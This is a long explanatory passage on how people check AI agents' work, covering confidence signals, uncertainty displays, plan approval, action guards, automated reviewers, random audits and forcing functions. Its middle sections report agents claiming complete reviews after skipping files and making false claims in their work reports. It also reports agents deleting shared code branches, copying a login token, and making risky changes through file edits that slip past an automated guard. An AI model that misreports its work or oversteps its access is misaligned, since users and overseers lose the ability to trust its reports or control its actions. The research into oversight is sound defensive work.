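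When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary trace (*g* = 0.85). This estimate is also uncertain, because it compares two sets of 11 judgements and its interval starts at about zero. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and they could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both, so if the effect is real, they lose that warning.

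The green ticks may be part of the reason. They came from the trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded meeting it. A user could easily mistake the tick for independent confirmation of the agent's claim.

Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to check. Nine of the 12 checked things such as the arithmetic, and several compared the screenshots with the text, but they missed errors elsewhere. Two of the four wrong answers were wrong because the agent had missed something. In one, it reported that no film met the user's criteria when one did. In the other, it named one member of Apple's board when it should have named three. Like the omissions in cited answers, such gaps don't show up when a user checks each statement. As one participant put it, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

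The study may also have made the ordinary trace look better than it would in daily use. Because participants could use the web, many did the task themselves, which would help them equally with either interface. Several said they wouldn't do this outside the study, especially when little was at stake. A list of assumptions might help more when people have only a minute, but it might also encourage them to look at the ticks and check nothing further.

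### Who writes the list of assumptions?

In both studies, the researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand. A product would need software to write them, and software may miss the same things people do. Park and colleagues gave six AI models the flawed reasoning from their study, and the models detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. A prompt to look for omissions raised detection to 90% but also produced false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. On an agent's trace, such a prompt might produce a long list of trivial assumptions, and users would again have to search for the one that matters.

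An incomplete list of assumptions could be worse than none if users think it covers everything. Two participants in the third study became suspicious when the interface showed few or no assumptions, but others may take a short list as a good sign.

The agent could also ask about an assumption before relying on it. Participants in the first study liked such questions and wanted more of them, preferably grouped into one interruption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that asking about every choice would burden users, and many choices come up only once the agent is at work. They suggest letting users edit the requirements before the agent starts and change its assumptions afterwards, without rerunning the whole task. A family that saw "not a Washington resident" could then correct it, and the agent would only need to look up the resident prices and recalculate the saving.

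## Does it help when the agent says how sure it is?

An agent can state its confidence in a result as a number or in words such as "I'm not sure". A user can read this in seconds, whereas reading a trace takes minutes. If the results with the lowest confidence are the most likely to be wrong, the user can inspect those and accept the rest.

### Sorting results by confidence

Suppose three agents each fill in a form with ten fields, and each gets two wrong. The user checks the fields in order of the agent's confidence, starting with the lowest.

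| Agent | Confidence in the right fields | Confidence in the wrong fields | Average confidence | Fields to check to catch both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for each | 80% for each | 80% | 7.3 on average |
| B | 99% for each | 95% for each | 98.2% | 2 |
| C | 65, 70, 75, 85, 85, 90, 95 and 95% | 60 and 80% | 80% | 5 |

An agent is calibrated on average if its average confidence matches the share of results it gets right. A and C meet this standard, while B is far too confident. But A gives every field the same confidence, so its scores can't help the user decide which fields to check first. With B, the user finds both errors by checking the two fields with the lowest confidence.

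Sorting depends on separation, meaning that right results get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right result has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. For C, all eight right fields have higher confidence than one error, and five have higher confidence than the other. That is 13 of 16 pairs, or 0.81, yet the user still has to check half the form to find both errors.

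Calibration matters for deciding when to stop checking. A user who trusted B's numbers and accepted everything above 90% without checking it would miss both errors.

Correcting an agent's average confidence may not make that confidence any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task, where its confidence was 44 percentage points too high on average. Rescaling the confidence scores removed almost all of this gap, but they distinguished correct placements from incorrect ones about as well as before (0.64 before rescaling and 0.62 after).

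### How well models separate right from wrong

A model can be badly overconfident and still give higher estimates to the problems it is more likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the question was unclear. For the other 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Separation was still 0.71, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the highly rated problems, but should expect most attempts to fail.

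*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found a similar pattern on simpler tasks. Every model tested on its 1,140 Python tasks overestimated its own success, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't.

For long research tasks, an agent's confidence seems useful only at the end. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models answered hard questions, mostly by searching the web, and stated their confidence after every step. Separation averaged 0.85 once the agent had finished. Halfway through, it was no better than 0.60 for any signal the researchers tried, so low confidence at that point is a poor reason to interrupt the agent. Li and colleagues think this is partly because agents often switch to a different line of search, so their early confidence refers to an approach they later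 drop.

Coding agents' estimates were much less accurate, even when made after the work was finished. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked another copy of each model how likely its solution was to be correct. Separation was between 0.51 and 0.58. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of its solutions worked. Estimates may have been better on the research tasks because a research question often lists conditions an answer must meet, while code can look right and still fail a test the agent has not seen. The coding models are also older than current ones.

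Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs first made its estimates more realistic. In one case, its estimate fell from 85% to 25% after it noticed that a later step would drop the new information from the output. But only two of the three models got better at separating right solutions from wrong ones, and those gains could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the request lowered confidence in right and wrong solutions by about the same amount, so it didn't help tell them apart.

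A confidence cut-off that is safe for one model can be unsafe for another. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) examined answers that models rated at least 90% likely to be correct. These made up 69% of JEV's answers, and 1.7% of them were wrong. For Solar Decide Flash, they made up 59% of answers, and 12.8% of them were wrong. A user who checked only the answers rated below 90%, and caught every error there, would leave errors in 1.2% of all answers with JEV and 7.5% with Solar Decide Flash.

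Models also tend to repeat the same few confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that the stated confidence of several models allowed only about 15 to 22 different cut-offs between more and less confident answers in mathematics. One model gave its highest value to about half of its coding answers. A user with time to check three-quarters of the answers could check all the less confident ones, but the stated confidence would not help them choose which of the rest to check.

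*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that an agent whose confidence scores separate its successes from its failures well may only be telling easy tasks from hard ones. That is enough for sorting a mixed queue of work, but it doesn't help a user choose between three attempts at the same task.

### How much review sorting could save

*The Checking Problem* estimates the saving for document work in regulated financial firms. Its author, Prerit Ahuja, gave four models six kinds of work, including extracting fields, screening names, reconciling balances and summarizing filings. Each model did each kind of work in three ways, for 72 combinations in total:

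- **Plain.** The model simply did the task.
- **Citations and confidence.** The model also cited a passage and stated its confidence for each item, and declined when the document had no answer.
- **Second pass.** The model did all of this, then checked its own output against the document.

Ahuja calculated how many items a reviewer would have to inspect, starting with the lowest-confidence items, to leave errors in no more than 1% of items. To imitate real use, Ahuja set the cut-off using half of the cases and applied it to the other half.

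| Way of working | Items to inspect | Combinations within the 1% limit | Average separation | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | No confidence stated | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 0.63 | 11.9 seconds |
| Second pass | 44% | 16 of 20 | 0.65 | 22.1 seconds |

Ahuja concludes that citations and confidence halve the amount of review, and that only the second pass exceeds the error limit. The table only weakly supports the second claim, because the two versions differ by a single combination. The second pass's review rate of 44% is also below the 47% a reviewer with perfect hindsight would have needed, which suggests that its cut-off skipped items that needed checking.

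The saving comes from a simulation with no human reviewers. It assumes that a reviewer finds every error in the items they inspect, which people often fail to do. The models began citing sources, stating confidence and declining questions at the same time, so the study can't show how much each change contributed.

The 100% figure is also an assumption, because Ahuja has the reviewer inspect everything when there is no stated confidence to sort by. But a reviewer who knows the error rate could check at random. If 10% of items are wrong, checking a random 90% leaves errors in 1% on average. In the plain versions, error rates ranged from zero for field extraction and summaries to 17% for reconciliation. Randomly checking just enough of each kind of work would mean inspecting about 49% on average, without any confidence signal. This figure is rough, since it pools the four models and a user would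 first have to measure the error rates. Still, it suggests that knowing which kinds of work go wrong could save as much review as stated confidence did.

Confidence was least useful on summaries of real filings, where separation was 0.52. A reviewer who started with the least confident statements would have found errors barely faster than one who picked statements at random.

### How people respond to doubt

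Users sometimes sort results by confidence and apply a cut-off, but more often they read a single answer and decide whether the agent sounds sure. In the best-known experiment on this, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. The AI's answers were right half the time. In two of the groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

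| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal expressions of doubt led to smaller changes that could be due to chance. Even with first-person doubt, people did no better than those who had no AI, nearly all of whom searched the web.

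The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt was unrelated to which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate when the AI expressed doubt (75.7%) as when it didn't (73.6%). Occasional doubt may therefore have made them more careful with every answer. This extra care helped because the AI was wrong half the time and people could do better by searching. If an agent is right 90% of the time, the same caution could lead people to replace right answers with their own mistakes.

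The exact words an agent uses to say how sure it is make a large difference to how much people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". An agent that chooses such phrases loosely can therefore make people rely on the same answer too much or too little.

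Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that phrases such as "I'm not sure…" motivate users to verify an agent's answer. They ran an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and report positive effects on user experience. People who verified answers through the agent's explanations reported less trust and reliance than people who checked the sources, but found the process more seamless. These differences are self-reported, so they don't show which kind of checking catches more errors.

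More detailed displays of uncertainty may backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer hard medical questions with an AI that was right half the time. The display showed either no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

Villavicencio and colleagues found that shading words to show uncertainty made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe by comparison. Showing a score for each step led people to check less outside the AI's answer, such as by searching the web, as if the scores were a substitute. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, and such scores often show high confidence even when the answer is wrong. People may respond better to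 a signal that clearly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### A friendly tone

An agent's tone can change how much people believe it, even though tone doesn't indicate accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. For some participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. A browser extension recorded which other pages people visited.

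The warm tone made no clear difference to how much people checked, but it made them more likely to agree with wrong answers, roughly doubling the odds in the study's statistical model. The estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may increase agreement whether or not the answer is right.

Checking depended much more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. To save time safely, a confidence signal would have to get habitual checkers to leave some results unchecked and everyone else to check a few.

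### What agents leave out of their final reports

Agents' final reports often omit important doubts, so users can't act on them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review files containing a few planted defects, in tasks such as a security audit. The files were small enough for each model to read in full, and the researchers asked each model to report the scope of its review.

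In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. The table compares these runs with those in which the agent read at least one line of every file.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
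| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |

When a review was incomplete, the agent said so only about one time in five. The agents that said so missed the most defects, but they warned the user that there was more to check. A report without such a warning was weak evidence that the review was complete. Even if none of the reports from the 366 complete reviews had a warning, only 37% of the reports without one would have come from complete reviews, compared with 32% of all runs.

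The rates may be lower in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem. Newer versions of several of the models have also come out since. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, since claiming to have read a file takes less effort than reading it. They did not test this explanation, but OpenAI has given a similar one for false claims by its older o3 model.

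In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents in real developer sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

They also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often alongside accurate statements. One agent combined the changes as asked, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the work to the wrong place.

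In another 7%, the agent presented an unproven cause as fact. In one case, the agent was trying to find out why an app had no sound. An earlier assessment in the same session was that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component's output carried no audio, and the user never saw the earlier doubt.

Sorting out each problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.6). These figures leave out the time users spent reading and thinking, so they cover only part of the time and effort a missed error takes.

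*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected accounts of failures from places such as Reddit, and 10.3% of them involved an agent misreporting what it had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. People post about failures more than successes, so this figure doesn't show how often agents misreport their work.

Another model can look for false or unsupported claims by comparing the agent's report with the record. Yang and colleagues built a checker that looks for the types of false claim they had found. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in real reports, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims. A user could check the flagged claims first instead of relying on the agent's own confidence. But the checker can't detect a mistake that left no sign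 in the record.

### Warnings on every answer

Major AI services display a standing notice that the system can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues observe that people often accept wrong answers anyway. The notice is true, but it can't help with sorting because it is the same for right and wrong answers. An agent that hedges on almost everything has the same problem. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 results right:

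| Results with a warning | Wrong results among those with a warning | Wrong results among those without |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 of 100 (10%) | No results without a warning |
| All 10 wrong ones and 80 right ones | 10 of 90 (11%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 8 wrong ones and 9 right ones | 8 of 17 (47%) | 2 of 83 (2.4%) |

When every result carries a warning, the user knows only that 10% of results are wrong, which they could have learned from the agent's track record. In the second row, they have to check 90 results to find the errors, while in the third they can find eight of the ten errors by checking 17.

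Constant hedging may also make important warnings less effective. If 80 of the first 90 warnings are unnecessary, users have good reason to stop reading them, much as they do with approval prompts.

An admission of uncertainty is most useful when it is specific enough to show the user where to look. If an agent reports that it opened 14 of 20 files and guessed one price, the user can read the other six files and look up the price. The user can also check the file count against the agent's log.

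## Where should a person check, if not everywhere?

Users can check where an agent reports uncertainty, but agents leave many uncertainties unreported. Users and designers therefore have to decide in advance where a person will check. The person could review the plan, the riskiest actions, the cases an automated checker flags, or a random sample. Designers can also change how people review, for example by making them pause before they accept.

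### Approving the plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but this doesn't show how many of those plans were flawed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a flawed one. Its 248 participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions one at a time, some could do both, and some neither.

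The table covers the 63 people who could do neither. The trust figures are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
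| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust was high for every task, but the share of correct results ranged from almost none to almost all. He et al. conclude that plausible plans mislead people. The currency task fits this conclusion. Its plan put two trades in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped a trade. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the flaw was still hard to see because the plan mentioned both trades.

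In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have caught this by reading the plan. He and colleagues still scored trust in that plan as justified, because they judged only the plan. They also scored trust in the credit card plan as mistaken, although the agent usually succeeded.

Editing the plan helped when the plan was at its worst, but damaged good plans. The currency task succeeded 10% and 13% of the time in the two groups that could edit, and never in the groups that couldn't. The alarm task succeeded 95% and 89% of the time without editing, but 75% and 82% with it. Correcting individual actions helped most with the trip, where success rose from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. Averaged over all six tasks, neither editing the plan nor correcting actions made a significant difference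 to success rates, and both took more mental effort.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so current agents would make fewer of these mistakes. All three high-risk tasks had flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones, so the study can't show whether higher stakes make people read plans more critically.

### Plans that list their assumptions

A plan may be easier to judge if it shows the agent's assumptions. Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a planning tool that marks each assumption and gives the evidence for it, explains the main decisions, and lists tests the finished code must pass. Developers can reject an assumption or comment on any line. In the study, 16 developers each planned two new features for a bookmarking app, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

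Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes in ordinary plan mode. They used the extra time to request more tests or evidence (20 requests, compared with 6) and to make more corrections to what the software should do (15, compared with 7).

The tool also made people more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan unsupervised (3.88 against 3.38 out of 5), but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. With only 16 people and three questions, the quiz could have missed a modest improvement in understanding.

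Felder and colleagues then had agents implement all 32 plans. The agents followed 31 of the 33 traceable requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, and 11 of the 18 added to ordinary plans. Waypoint also instructs the agent to record evidence for each requirement as it works, so the difference may not be due to better review. All 32 implementations passed every test of the requested features, as did 16 runs with no plan, so the nine or ten extra minutes of review produced no measured improvement in the tested behaviour of these two features.

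The extra time may be worth more on a large task, where a wrong assumption can spoil days of work. But someone still has to check what the agent does afterwards. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 coding-agent runs, which found that agents often departed from their plans.

### Approving only what is hard to undo

Designers can also let most actions run and ask a person about the few that could do lasting damage. Mozannar and colleagues call this an action guard. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action in advance as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible and runs without approval, while uploading a file is always irreversible and needs the user's approval. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model checks whether each click needs approval.

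*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) adds the size of the possible damage as a criterion for when a person should check. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. Categories that are too broad make harmless actions wait for approval, and ones that are too narrow make the rules a lot of work to keep up to date.

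People disagree about which actions an agent should ask them to approve. Of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI, six thought it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, while two wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary. Several wanted to approve payments.

Whoever decides which actions need checking can get it wrong. Developers know what a command does in general but not whether a particular user has a backup. Users know their own situation but may not understand the command. A model can take both into account, but it can also misread the user's intention. Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes includes a case where an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and one where an agent copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Deleting the copied token doesn't help if someone has already read it.

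An action can also bypass the guard. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which many risky changes escaped the automated check because the agent made them by editing files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes building a queue meant to hold certain actions until a person approved them. An audit found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing. The simplest way to test such a guard is to refuse a real action and see whether the action stops.

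The rules can loosen as evidence builds up, but Jarmak recommends loosening them for one type of action at a time. Hundreds of successful server restarts are no evidence that an agent can change passwords safely. The record should also include corrections. If a reviewer approves every database query, but only after fixing the dates, the approval rate is 100% but the agent still isn't ready to work alone. Jarmak would still require a person to approve irreversible actions with wide effects, however good the agent's record.

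### Tests and automated reviewers

A test or a second AI model can check every action without getting tired, so people can review only what it flags. But the user then has to trust the checker as well as the agent. In the Waypoint study, one of the 32 implementations passed every feature test even though the agent had stopped early and left out the planned web and mobile changes. The tests missed this because they didn't cover the interface.

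An automated reviewer that misses fewer errors also raises more false alarms. Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages, which together missed 17% of actions that had gone too far and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones in early tests. According to gu-log (2026), the first stage alone missed only 6.6% but wrongly flagged 8.5%.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them go too far, and a person handles any flagged actions.

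| | Bad actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 | 17% |

The first stage alone would catch ten more bad actions but interrupt people about 8,100 more times. People would probably still miss some of those ten, because they tend to overlook problems that turn up once in 90 cases.

Some evidence suggests that selecting cases for people to review works better than spreading their attention evenly. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which targeted review detected about 15% more misbehaviour than blanket oversight, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The agents were misbehaving covertly, so the gain may differ for ordinary mistakes.

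Adding checkers helps only if they miss different errors. Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a checker catches 80% of its errors, which leaves an error rate of 2%. A second checker that also catches 80%, independently of the first, would reduce this to 0.4%. If it misses exactly the same errors, the rate stays at 2%. When the same model writes both the code and its tests, the tests are likely to miss some of the code's errors, because both can reflect the same misunderstanding of the task.

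### Random audits

People who review only the cases a checker flags never find out what it misses, so Jarmak recommends also reviewing a sample of the cases it passed. A random audit catches few errors, since checking 5% of the work finds at most about 5% of the mistakes. It is mainly useful for keeping the estimate of the error rate current, including after the user has seen enough clean audits to stop checking everything.

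Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and someone audits five at random. An update then raises the error rate from 0.5% to 5%. On average, the auditor finds the first error after 20 audits, or four days. By then the agent has made about 20 errors. If the auditor instead checks 20 actions a day after each update, they find the first error after one day on average, and the agent has made about five errors by then.

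A team can check a larger share of risky work, but it then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose 90% of an agent's bookings are domestic and 10% are international. The team checks 50 of each and finds one error in the domestic bookings and five in the international ones. The error rate in the sample is 6%, but weighting each kind of booking by how common it is gives an estimate of 2.8% for all bookings (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%).

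Auditors also miss errors. A team can measure how often by adding a few items with known mistakes to the sample. If auditors catch only half of those and find errors in 2% of the real items, the true error rate is probably nearer 4%.

This case for random audits rests on statistics and Jarmak's engineering advice, not on any experiment with people auditing agents. The clearest weakness of random audits is that they are unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one action in 100,000 would destroy a database, an auditor checking five a day would need about 55 years on average to come across one, and would find it too late.

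### Making people think before they accept

A reviewer may still approve a selected action by reflex. A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first or delaying the AI's. Jarmak describes the best-known test, a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. Forcing functions reduced over-reliance where explanations had not, though they didn't eliminate it. The most effective designs were also the least popular, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

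*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested adding a pause only when people's trust was high. People answered 30 science questions with help from a simulated AI and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. When trust was above 8, some had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their final one. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

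Limiting pauses to a few decisions also keeps the total delay short. Ten seconds on each of 200 approvals adds 33 minutes, while ten seconds on the five most important ones adds less than a minute. Jarmak suggests placing the pauses where people already think they know what they want. This draws on a study of 20 programmers, who checked code suggestions less carefully when carrying out a settled plan than when still exploring. Nobody has tested whether people reviewing an agent's work do the same.

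The question a prompt asks also matters. A user can tick "Have you reviewed this?" without reading anything, but has to find the receipt to answer "Which receipt supports this amount?" People may still learn to type a meaningless answer, so a team should measure how many errors the question catches after weeks of use. A team that relies on satisfaction scores instead will probably remove the designs that work best.

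### Agents that adapt to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason propose more broadly that an AI should change what it shows according to how much the user trusts it. They first measured how trust affected decisions. In one experiment, 20 doctors diagnosed cases from written symptoms, saw the AI's diagnosis and made a final choice. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

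These rates cover only cases where the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Committing to a diagnosis first is itself a forcing function, yet the doctors still switched to a wrong one about a quarter of the time when their trust was high. The figures don't prove that trust caused the switching, because they pool answers from different doctors, and those who reported high trust may have been more willing to change their minds in general.

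An adaptive AI showed supporting arguments for its answer when a user's trust was below 5 and counter-arguments when it was above 8. In tests with doctors and laypeople, the supporting arguments reduced under-reliance and the counter-arguments reduced over-reliance. Showing the arguments every time was less useful, and constant supporting arguments made the doctors less accurate overall.

The researchers also tried this with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two groups of 30 laypeople. The table again covers cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

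| | Same display throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

A real agent would have trouble knowing when to adapt to a user's trust. Participants reported their trust after every question and immediately learned whether the AI had been right. At work, asking for a trust rating after every action would add another prompt, and the right answer may not emerge for weeks. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the history of the interaction. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust, and none of the methods was good at detecting very high or very low trust.

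Whether high trust is a mistake depends on how accurate the agent is. The simulated AI was right at most 71% of the time, so a user who rated their trust in it at 9 out of 10 probably trusted it too much. The same rating would be reasonable for an agent that is right 99% of the time, and showing users arguments against its answers could lead them to reject good work.

### Does adapting to trust steer the user?

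An agent that adapts in this way chooses its arguments for their effect on the user. Two doctors with the same patient could ask about the same diagnosis, and one could see arguments for it while the other sees arguments against it, without either knowing why. A company that wanted people to use its agent more could also use the estimate of each user's trust to reassure those who doubt the agent, but never caution those who trust it too much.

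Srinivasan and Thomason write that they don't intend to manipulate people, and they recommend telling users that the system models their trust. But when trust was low, one of their designs displayed a deceptive message, "The AI is thinking...", for ten seconds, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't help people make better decisions.

Defenders can reply that every display influences people. An agent that always argues for its answer pushes users towards accepting it, as the experiments on explanations showed, and a doctor may welcome a reminder of what else could be wrong. This reply is convincing only if the arguments are true and every user can see both sides, so that the agent chooses only what to show first. Only telling users that the system adapts protects them less, because they still can't tell what it left out.

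Designers can avoid most of the problem by adapting the agent's behavior to the action instead of the user. An agent that pauses before every large payment, whoever the user is, doesn't need to guess how much that person trusts it. But the pauses wouldn't help people who trust the agent too little, and they had the larger gains in the test with Llama.

### An agent that processes expense claims

Suppose a firm's agent handles 1,000 expense claims a month. It records each claim, pays or rejects it, updates employees' bank details and deletes old receipts. For each type of action, the firm can compare the time a check takes with the time it saves.

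Let *c* be the minutes a check takes, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and *S* the minutes saved by catching one before the action happens. Checking is worthwhile if the agent's error rate is above *c*/(*dS*). The figures below are invented, with *d* set to 80% and lost money converted into minutes of work.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | *S* | *c* | Break-even error rate | Agent's error rate |
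|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record date and category | Yes | 10 | 1 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Pay a claim up to $500 | Usually, from the next claim | 30 | 2 | 8.3% | 2% |
| Pay a claim over $500 | Sometimes | 300 | 5 | 2.1% | 4% |
| Reject a claim | Yes, but the employee loses time | 60 | 4 | 8.3% | 15% |
| Change bank details | Not once money has gone out | 1,200 | 5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Delete old receipts | No | 600 | 2 | 0.4% | 1% |

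The last four actions have error rates above their break-even rates, so a person should check them in advance. Deletions no longer need approval if the agent moves receipts to an archive instead, because restoring one takes perhaps five minutes, which raises the break-even rate to 50%.

The error rates for recording details and paying small claims are below their break-even rates, so having a person check every case would cost more than it saves. Software can compare the recorded amount with the receipt and look for duplicate claims, and a person can audit a random sample.

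| Review | Number per month | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve payments over $500 | 50 | 250 |
| Approve rejections | 100 | 400 |
| Approve new bank details | 10 | 50 |
| Audit small claims at random | 40 | 120 |
| Total | 200 | 820 |

This takes about 14 hours a month. Checking every record and payment, as well as the rejections and bank details, would take about 57 hours. The additional checks on records and small claims would take 2,700 minutes and save about 570.

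The audit can also show when to change the arrangement. Suppose the firm goes back to checking every small payment if it finds three or more wrong payments among the 40 it audits. If the true error rate is still 2%, this happens by chance in about 5% of months. If an update has raised the rate to 12%, it happens in 87% of months, provided the auditor recognizes every error.

The approvals are worthwhile only if reviewers read what they approve. If reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the break-even rate would rise to about 12% for large payments and 3% for bank details, and neither check would pay for itself. With only ten changes of bank details a month, the firm has time for a forcing function, such as having the reviewer phone the employee on a number already on file and type in the account number before seeing the agent's version.

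Reviewing actions one at a time can miss two kinds of error. An employee could split a $2,400 expense into six claims of $400 to stay under the limit, so the software also has to add up each person's claims. The agent could also misread the expense policy and repeat the mistake all month. If that affected 5% of the 1,000 claims, it would make 50 wrong decisions, so it makes sense for an accountant to spend 20 minutes approving the agent's summary of the rules before it starts.
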